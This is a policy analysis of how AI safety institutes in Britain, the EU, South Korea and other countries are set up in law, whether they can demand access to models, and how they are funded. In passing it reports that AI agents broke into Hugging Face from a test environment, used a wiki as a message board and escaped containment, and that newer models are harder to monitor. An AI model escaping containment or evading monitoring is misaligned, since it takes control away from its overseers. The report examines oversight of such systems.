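The American government called the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for November 2024 in San Francisco. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises. One exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. AISI has separate arrangements with other countries, including a May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute.

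None of this gives British or American tests legal standing in the other country, and neither country's national law requires testing. The EU's Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions. A developer could presumably offer AISI's findings as evidence, but the AI Office would decide how much weight to give them. In the White House's September request, American officials wanted their own review even of models that a close ally was ready to test, which shows how far governments are from relying on each other's results.

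There is also a scientific obstacle, because institutes that test the same model may get results that can't be compared. In the Sonnet test, the American institute found the model slightly worse than the best comparison model on cybersecurity, while the British one found it better. Both could be right, because they used different challenges. Shared software helps with part of this problem, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect, but institutes can still run the same software on different tasks.

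Sharing the tasks themselves would solve that, but 32 of AISI's 47 cybersecurity challenges in the Sonnet test were private. If a private challenge leaks, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and the score no longer measures the model's ability. Every institute that receives a copy makes a leak more likely.

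## An institute without a law: the United Kingdom and its promised bill

No Act of Parliament set up Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and none gives it a right to access a model. In 2024 Labour promised a law on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 the government hadn't introduced one, and a senior minister was arguing against it. Britain is therefore a good place to see how much an institute can do with only ministers' support and companies' goodwill.

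### What ministers can change without Parliament

British ministers can set up a unit inside a department without passing a law, provided it does nothing that requires special legal powers. AISI met that condition because asking a company for early access to a model requires no such powers. It is legally part of the government rather than a separate body, so its staff are civil servants and ministers answer for what it does.

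Ministers created AISI without an Act of Parliament, and they could change or close it the same way. They could replace its directors, drop a subject such as loss of control over AI, stop it publishing or merge it into another body. In 2025 they changed its name and stated priorities. But they would need an Act to let AISI demand a model from a company or fine the company for refusing.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and within a week had spread responsibility for technology policy across government (James Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He also abolished the technology department, AISI's parent. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by September ministers were admitting that parts of the department still had no assigned place in government. On 30 November, when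 AISI posted the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), its website still listed the institute as part of the abolished department.

AISI kept working through all this. Burnham has called it "a global asset" and credits Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded it. An informal institute can survive a change of governing party and the loss of its department. But none of the three prime ministers since 2023 has wanted to close AISI, so its survival is little guide to what would happen under one who did.

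### The bill that hasn't come

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, made a similar commitment, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Developers can tell from the manifesto's wording that the law would cover few companies, but not what it would require of them.

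Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. It would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day.

In January 2025 the government published its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for increasing the use of AI in Britain. In the introduction, quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), Kyle wrote that Britain should lead the world in seizing AI's opportunities, as it had already done on safety. The government's emphasis had moved towards growth, but the institute's position had not changed.

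The reasons for the delay kept changing. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this bill would take at least another year.

By autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was questioning whether Britain needed a bill. At Labour's conference he said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

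This is a weak argument. Breese quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't forbid it to train. Even a ban on training in Britain wouldn't affect models trained in California, which are most of what AISI tests.

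Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a better reason on 6 December when he told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he also rejected compulsory independent testing because the United States and China dominate frontier development, which limits what Britain can achieve alone.

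The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers one related power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, they hadn't used it by mid-October. The power is a poor substitute for a frontier law because it is aimed at illegal content, and a developer could challenge any attempt to use it as one.

### Is a repeated promise worse than none?

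Promising a law makes planning harder at first. In 2024, developers had good reason to expect a British law but no text to prepare for, so they couldn't tell which investments would be useful under it. Without the promise, they could have planned around the existing rules.

The effect fades as companies stop believing the promise. Imagine a developer that starts with a 50% belief that the government is serious. It thinks a serious government would pass the bill in any given year with a probability of 60%, and that an unserious one never would. At the start, it expects a law within a year with a probability of 30%. After two years without one, its belief that the government is serious falls to

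$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4^2}{0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5} \approx 14\%$$

The developer now puts the chance of a law in the following year at about 8%. It is more certain than it was in 2024, because it is fairly sure that no law will pass. This hurts the government most, since its next announcement will do less to make companies prepare early.

Those numbers leave out new information, much of which came in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Britain changed its prime minister, and ministers began making conflicting statements about regulation. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later he played down the prospect of a bill. On 30 November the Prime Minister called for international guardrails, and six days later Reynolds rejected mandatory testing.

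A developer reading these statements can't tell whether ministers are preparing a law, waiting for an international agreement or hoping the pressure passes. Labour's manifesto promise gave critics something to quote, but it probably explains little of this uncertainty, since ministers would have faced the same pressure after the summer's incidents without it.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The most detailed parliamentary case for legislation is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

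The committee heard its first evidence on 13 October (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. The committee put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials. This order was sensible because the companies had to answer specific criticisms and AISI spoke after hearing both sides.

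The report also cites MI5's director general, who described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. It notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control afterwards.

Its economic argument is that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. Using OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, it says the British economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure comes from the top of the range, and the bottom gives roughly £120 billion. Both figures cover the gains from AI in general, so neither shows how much a safety law would add by increasing trust.

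The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. There is no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Companies' safety claims lack independent verification.
4. Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
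6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to hold anyone liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee makes recommendations on all ten. It says no single approach is enough and suggests that Britain may need five together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

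The committee complains that AISI's access to models relies on cooperation that companies can withdraw. MPs had found the same problem two years earlier. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

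The power to halt deployment addresses a different weakness, which is that developers can release a model even if AISI thinks it is too dangerous. The committee says that decisions about which risks society accepts must ultimately rest with government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. AISI would therefore supply the evidence, but someone else would order the halt.

In its summary, the committee says that AISI "is not a regulator", but it doesn't propose making AISI one or name another body to enforce the new duties. Other proposals are more specific. Ritchie and colleagues, at the research organisation GovAI, want a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, working from broad principles. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many regulators deal with parts of AI but that no single body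 coordinates them. The Joint Committee wants a new oversight body with enforcement powers, covering the whole supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

The first of the ten gaps needs attention before some of the others. Without a defined level of acceptable risk, a developer would learn very little from a duty to "prevent harm", because no test can show that a model will never hurt anyone. The use of a power to halt deployment would be similarly unpredictable. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are much easier to legislate for, since Parliament could copy the working parts of laws already in force elsewhere and correct their omissions, such as the theft of model weights, which the American states' laws do not cover.

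### The government's answer so far

Governments normally have two months to respond to a committee report, so a formal reply would be due in mid-January 2027. The closest thing to a reply came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of other committees' chairs.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree on. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

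Byrne welcomed these principles and told Burnham they echoed many of the committee's own, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The two sets overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, and Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. But his principles include no power to obtain a model or halt its release. Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation, and he hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

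Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, which leaves AISI's access to their models voluntary. He did promise to pass a cyber security and resilience bill, which would make essential services, data centres and managed IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill should make Britain harder to attack, but the government's summary mentions no duty on frontier developers to test their models.

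Reynolds' comments on 6 December answered the committee's second gap more directly. He was against a compulsory test.

### Should AISI stay informal?

AISI's supporters can point to the good record it has built without a statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests and attracted top technical staff, although it pays less than private companies. Its scope can also change quickly. If models suddenly became much better at a kind of crime that no legislator had thought of, AISI could start testing for it the next day, whereas a body whose functions were listed in an Act might first have to check that the Act allowed it.

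This is mostly an argument for a well-drafted Act. Parliament could give the institute a broad purpose, such as studying severe risks from advanced AI, and leave the choice of tests to its staff. It could also let the institute set its own pay, which might make hiring easier.

Companies' trust is harder to write into law. A developer may share an early model with its safeguards switched off because the researchers testing it can't punish the company. If those researchers could demand the model, the company's lawyers might hand over only what the statute required. AISI would gain a guaranteed minimum but might lose informal help, such as early versions and conversations with engineers.

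At least one large company doesn't seem worried about mandatory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) says that government testing of the most advanced models before release should become "mandatory under the rule of law". But Microsoft already has a partnership with AISI and may expect a rule limited to "frontier-defining" models to apply mainly to its competitors, so its support doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI would cooperate as freely if testing were compulsory.

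Continuity and accountability are better reasons to legislate. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed how uncertain this was. The public saw the letter because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it, but another prime minister could have kept it private. An Act could require the institute to report to Parliament every year and let its directors publish warnings without a minister's permission.

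A statutory body can still face concerns about its independence. The research funder ARIA has its own Act of Parliament, but its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, planned to stay in the post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A similar dispute could arise over a statutory AISI unless its Act set strict rules on outside jobs.

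A middle course is to make AISI an arm's-length body. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends this. The paper praises AISI's cooperative approach and wants it to keep advancing the science, but leaves open whether a new regulator or existing ones should enforce the law.

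The proposal would put some distance between AISI's findings and the ministers who might dislike them. But British arm's-length bodies include executive agencies, which ministers can create without an Act and which remain legally part of a department. If AISI became one, a minister could still close it, even though it would have its own management. Parliament would have to establish AISI by statute to prevent that, and would have to add a separate power to give it a right of access to models.

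### What can Britain make a foreign developer do?

Reynolds' objection is serious because most frontier developers are abroad. Ritchie and colleagues say Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which was founded in London and is the only frontier developer with deep British roots. A law that burdened it more than other developers might encourage it to move work elsewhere.

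Copyright law illustrates the limits. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in Britain for copying its pictures to train an image generator. According to Breese, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK, and it dropped that part of its claim.

A law can avoid this difficulty by imposing duties on any developer that sells a model in Britain, wherever the model was trained. Caputo and colleagues also hope for a "London Effect", in which a company follows British rules everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running two. They would extend the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain, even if those companies had never sold a model there. But Britain would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no British staff, assets or customers.

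How much a developer will put up with depends on what the law asks. Take a made-up company that earns £25 billion a year, £1 billion of it in Britain, and launches five major models a year. Each launch raises its profits by 10%, and a British test delays the launch by four weeks, or one-thirteenth of a year. The yearly cost is

$$\text{Delay in Britain only: } 5 \times 10\% \times \frac{£1\text{bn}}{13} \approx £38\text{m}$$

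$$\text{Delay worldwide: } 5 \times 10\% \times \frac{£25\text{bn}}{13} \approx £960\text{m}$$

The company would probably accept the first cost to keep £1 billion of British profit. The second would use up nearly all of it, so the company might well leave. But the cheaper rule protects Britain less, because criminals abroad could use the model against a British hospital while AISI was still testing it. British customers would also wait four weeks for every new model, a mild form of the isolation Reynolds fears.

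The American government is a bigger obstacle than the cost. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until its own officials had tested them. If a British Act had required the companies to hand over those models, they would have had to defy one of the two governments. They would probably have obeyed Washington, which had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier. A power to demand unreleased American models would therefore be of little use without an understanding with the United States.

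Caputo and colleagues propose that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign authorities where it can and act directly only in emergencies. This would suit the US government, but it requires a foreign authority that can give credible assurances. The American institute tests models but doesn't regulate them, and its tests are voluntary too.

Open-weight models raise the opposite problem. AISI needs no permission to test a Chinese model that anyone can download, but no British order can recall the copies. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates to draw them into the system. The evaluations are practical, but the certificates would conflict with AISI's long-standing refusal to declare any model safe.

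Britain has the most leverage when it asks companies for something they already do elsewhere. The largest developers must already report serious incidents in California and the EU, and sending the same report to the British government would take almost no extra work. No company is likely to give up the British market over that, so fear of losing access to new models is a poor reason to put off a reporting law.

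## Institutes written into law: the European Union, South Korea and other models

Parliament could put Britain's AISI on a statutory footing and still leave it without a right to test a single model. A law on a testing body can settle three separate matters:

- whether the body exists, so that a minister alone can't close it
- what it does, so that a minister alone can't redirect it
- what it, or another authority, can compel companies to hand over

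The American bill, H.R. 9363, would write the US institute and its tasks into law but expressly deny it regulatory powers. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, contains some of the strongest powers that any government has over frontier developers, but it gives the AI Office itself less protection than might be expected given those powers.

### Who holds the powers in Brussels

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it by its own decision on 24 January 2024. The Act's enforcement rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring*, give the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties on general-purpose models and require it to entrust the work to the Office. They define the Office as a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate body.

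The Commission could therefore probably rename the Office or reorganise its units without a new law, but it couldn't drop the enforcement work, which the Act assigns to the Commission. The Act protects this work better than it protects the Office, whereas in Britain ministers could end both the organisation and its work. Assigning enforcement to the Commission also means that a frontier developer answers to one enforcer for these duties rather than 27 national ones.

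### From a question to a recall

The EU's AI Office does most of its supervision informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official European Commission answer to a common question, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first choice. The Office keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues aren't enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power, under Article 91 of the Act, is to request a developer's documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

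Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to assess compliance, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it.

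The Commission can then ask for changes under Article 93, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Testing is especially important because the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It needs no evaluation to ask a developer to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation. The article doesn't require one for a recall either, though a recall must still be "necessary and appropriate". A developer can also offer commitments before the Commission requests any measures, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

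Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently refusing any of these requests, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's other rules for its models. For Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no separate maximum for this. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

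A developer can therefore predict the procedure and the maximum penalty fairly well. Predicting what evidence would justify a "serious and substantiated concern" is harder, because the Commission hasn't yet applied the phrase in a public case.

### Sixty outside experts

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel sends the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model even if the developer has answered every question. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, and its members can carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf.

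The panel's 60 members, who include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Most work in universities, according to the European Commission. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. No country may have more than three members, and at least 80% must come from the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area and EFTA, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. These quotas help the panel's legitimacy across Europe but may exclude some good evaluators, since many specialists work in the United States.

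The panel has already influenced an investigation. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Such advice is very useful to a small office because experts in the field can spot what a company's voluntary account has left out.

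### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was headed "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, with questions about safety, security, copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking to the Office informally. This fits the Commission's published guidelines, in which, as Christoph notes, the Commission promises companies that sign the Code of Practice more trust and fewer questions than those that don't. A company can therefore face fewer formal demands if it cooperates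 early.

In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when it arrived. The date matters because developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

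The first real test involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which had voluntarily given the Office documents about the summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including on reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

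The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a measure or a fine. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three European advocacy groups urged it to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

Four months is too short to judge the AI Office's approach timid. The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. Christoph points out that none of the early platform cases produced a fine in the first year. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, developers can expect formal questions now and fines, if any, after August 2027.

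### Does the Act reach a model that escapes from a test?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement. Some lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified whether it does as the central question in the case.

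The Commission can plausibly answer that some duties begin before release, since developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Both companies also sell other models in the EU, and a failure to contain an unreleased model is evidence of how well the company manages risk generally. The companies could reply that an exemption for testing means little if the Commission can investigate the tests anyway. Neither side can be sure which reading is right until a court decides or the legislature amends the Act.

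If the companies are right, the EU AI Office may have its strongest powers, including compulsory access, only once a model is on the market. Britain's AISI does its most useful work before then, on versions that developers share voluntarily and can still change.

### An institute inside a regulator

The Office is legally a regulator, but it also does some of an institute's work, such as running workshops on how to test models. In August it announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, to support its work on testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Abate is also listed as a panel member.

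The Office resembles AISI much less in its output. AISI has published detailed test results on named models, such as Mythos Preview, while the Office's best-known work so far is rules, guidance and letters to companies.

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. By either count, the unit has only slightly more people than the number of companies that got the first requests. The campaign group Pour Demain, which helped write the open letter, has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose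 models by 2030.

The Office can't simply reassign its other staff to help, because it also enforces the Act against AI products whose maker built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a frontier developer, and against AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supplies some of the missing expertise. By 10 September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier version of Mythos in the spring, before the Office could demand anything. So Europe's best-documented access to a frontier model, like AISI's, began with a company's offer.

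The Office is also looking for ways to use outsiders. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on "embedded evaluations", which give independent testers employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over a long period. The open questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include who should grade the testers, how much they may publish, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. The answers will determine whether such testers could do the work of a larger public staff. If a company could redact the main findings indefinitely, the public would learn very little, even though the Office would learn a lot.

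### South Korea: a law that permits an institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a few weeks before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the institute a legal basis.

Article 12 says that the Minister of Science and ICT "may" operate an AI safety institute. A minister who closed it would be giving up an option, not breaking a duty, so the institute's existence is less secure than its mention in a statute suggests. The article protects the institute's purpose better, because it lists the work:

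- identifying and analysing risks to AI safety
- research on safety policy
- research on criteria and methods for evaluating safety
- research on safety technology and standards
- cooperation with other countries
- support for carrying out the Act's safety duties on the most advanced systems

A presidential decree can add further tasks. The government can amend a decree without a new vote in the Assembly, so this is a sensible way to keep the list up to date. It also lets the government widen the institute's work.

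South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body, and its staff study and advise. The ministry enforces the Act. If it suspects a breach, it can demand materials, inspect a company's premises and order the company to correct the problem. The Act doesn't give the institute any of these powers, or a right to receive a model before release.

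South Korea separates research from enforcement more clearly than the EU does, because a Korean developer that shares a model with the institute is not giving it directly to the body that can fine the developer. The separation is incomplete, since the same minister oversees the Act's enforcement and may decide whether the institute continues. Article 12 also does not stop the institute from telling the ministry what it finds. A careful developer would therefore want a written agreement on how the institute and the ministry share information before lending the institute an unreleased model.

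The ministry also has little leverage, because its fines stop at about $20,000. A foreign developer concerned only with money might pay the fine and refuse to share its model, whereas in the EU the same refusal could bring a fine of €15 million or more. The developer would be more likely to comply for the sake of a good relationship with the Korean government.

### Hosts and ministerial decisions

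Most other institutes rest on a government decision and borrow their legal identity from a host.

No law establishes Japan's institute, but it has a stable employer and budget holder because it is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which has its own statute. Several ministries help steer the institute. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it sets no fines and gives the institute no right to demand a model.

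Canadian ministers set up their institute within the federal industry department. Government researchers at the National Research Council do part of its work, and CIFAR, a research organisation, runs a programme for outside scientists. A bill that would have created a federal AI regulator lapsed in January 2025, so the institute started work without a companion law. As with AISI, a later minister could close it with an announcement.

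Australia's government announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 and put it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute advises ministers and existing regulators, and the regulators remain responsible for enforcing the law.

Singapore and India use two other designs. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The government could transfer the role elsewhere, but the researchers would still have a university to work in, so their expertise is better protected than the institute's title. A company may hesitate to share its most sensitive model with a university, because universities tend to value publication and have many visitors.

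India announced a "hub-and-spoke" institute in January 2025, as part of the government's IndiaAI Mission. A small centre coordinates projects at universities and other partners. A network can call on more specialists than one laboratory could hire, and it would be harder for a minister to dismantle. But it is badly suited to testing an unreleased frontier model, because each additional site that handles the model increases the risk of a leak.

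### A secure institute that can't demand a model

Parliament could have given AISI a statute like South Korea's in 2025, but one that also required ministers to maintain the institute. The law would have listed AISI's tasks without giving it a right of access to models. AISI would therefore have had no legal claim to new American models when the White House requested in September 2026 that they be kept from it.

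The Act wouldn't have changed the outcome. AISI would still have had to wait, or test the public versions after launch. It could have published the refusal if the Act let its directors do so without a minister's permission. Some companies would dislike that publicity, but these companies were doing what their own government wanted, so it would probably have had little effect.

The statute would help if AISI reported that a popular model was dangerous and a minister wanted to protect an investment deal with its developer. The minister couldn't abolish the institute or tell it to stop studying the subject. Staff could also plan research that takes several years, and companies would know that a partnership wouldn't end with the next reshuffle. These benefits are worth having, but most depend on the institute already having something to test.

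### An office with strong powers and forty specialists

The EU shows the opposite problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a 40-person safety unit can work on evaluations, while the rest read reports, answer companies and prepare legal cases. Each thorough evaluation needs a team of six for eight weeks, and each team works 48 weeks a year. Twenty people make three full teams, so the unit can complete

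$$3 \times \frac{48}{8} = 18 \text{ evaluations a year}$$

Epoch AI counted about 18 models above the EU's threshold in May 2026, almost exactly as many as the unit could test. Testing each of them once would leave nobody free for new releases, updated versions or a sudden incident.

A short-staffed office can still enforce some duties well. It doesn't need a laboratory to prove that a company missed a deadline or refused to answer a question, and the threat of a fine takes no resources to maintain. Tips can also help, and the Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on other developers' models.

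Proving that a model is too dangerous is much harder. The company will have more engineers, better knowledge of the model and good lawyers, and it can challenge the Office's decision in court. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk, so a shortage of testers limits its legal powers as well as its knowledge. It can hire outside experts, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Many of those people also work for, or are paid by, the companies they would be testing.

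This weakness affects developers as well as the public. If the Office can examine only a few models closely, a company can't tell whether its safeguards satisfy the law or the Office just hasn't looked at them yet. The open letter made a related complaint, that the heaviest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

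The staffed institute without powers probably produces more knowledge about dangerous models than the office with powers while developers cooperate, and AISI's record in 2026 supports this. The office is better placed once a developer stops cooperating, as long as it can hire or borrow people to use its powers. A staff shortage takes time to fix, but it is usually easier to fix than a missing legal power, which requires a new act of the legislature.

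### Legal basis, parent body and power to compel

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis of the testing body | Parent or host | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission decision of 2024; the AI Act assigns its enforcement work | European Commission | Yes: information, model access, risk reduction and recall, backed by fines. Its reach over unreleased models is disputed |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, which permits the minister to operate an institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None for the institute; the ministry can demand materials and order corrections |
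| Japan | Government decision; the host agency has its own statute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| Canada | Ministerial decision | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| Australia | Government decision | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |
| Singapore | Government designation of an existing research centre | Nanyang Technological University, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority | None |
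| India | Government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, with partner institutions | None |
| United Kingdom | Ministerial decision | Central government; its original department was abolished in 2026 | None |
| United States | Executive decision; H.R. 9363 would provide a statute | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None for the institute; the Commerce Department has export controls |

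## How secure the institutes' funding is

A law can keep an AI safety institute open without giving it money to test anything. The institute's funding is secure if it receives enough for its work, knows several years ahead how much it will get, can't lose the money because one official changes their mind, and is free to hire the specialists it needs. An institute can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

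### Large yearly budgets and small fixed ones

Suppose, with invented figures, that one institute receives $30 million a year, but after every year there is a 20% chance that politicians end the funding for good. A second institute receives $20 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Over the five years, their expected totals in millions of dollars are:

$$30 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4) \approx 101 \qquad\qquad 20 \times 5 = 100$$

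The two institutes get almost the same amount on average, but the first can safely promise only one year of it. A researcher who joins the first institute today has a 41% chance of still having a funded job in the fifth year. Someone with a well-paid job at a developer may not take that risk. The second institute can offer five-year contracts, rent computing power for longer at a lower price, and start research that won't produce results for three years.

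A fixed budget can become too small, though. Models can complete longer tasks each year, and longer tasks cost more to test. An institute kept on its 2026 budget until 2031 would have secure funding but might no longer be able to do useful testing. A guaranteed minimum for several years, with extra money when the legislature approves it, would avoid most of this problem.

Canada has the smaller, longer kind of budget. In 2024 its government promised the country's institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The promise is weaker than the guarantee in the example because Parliament still votes on spending every year and a new government could drop the plan.

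### Authorisation and appropriation

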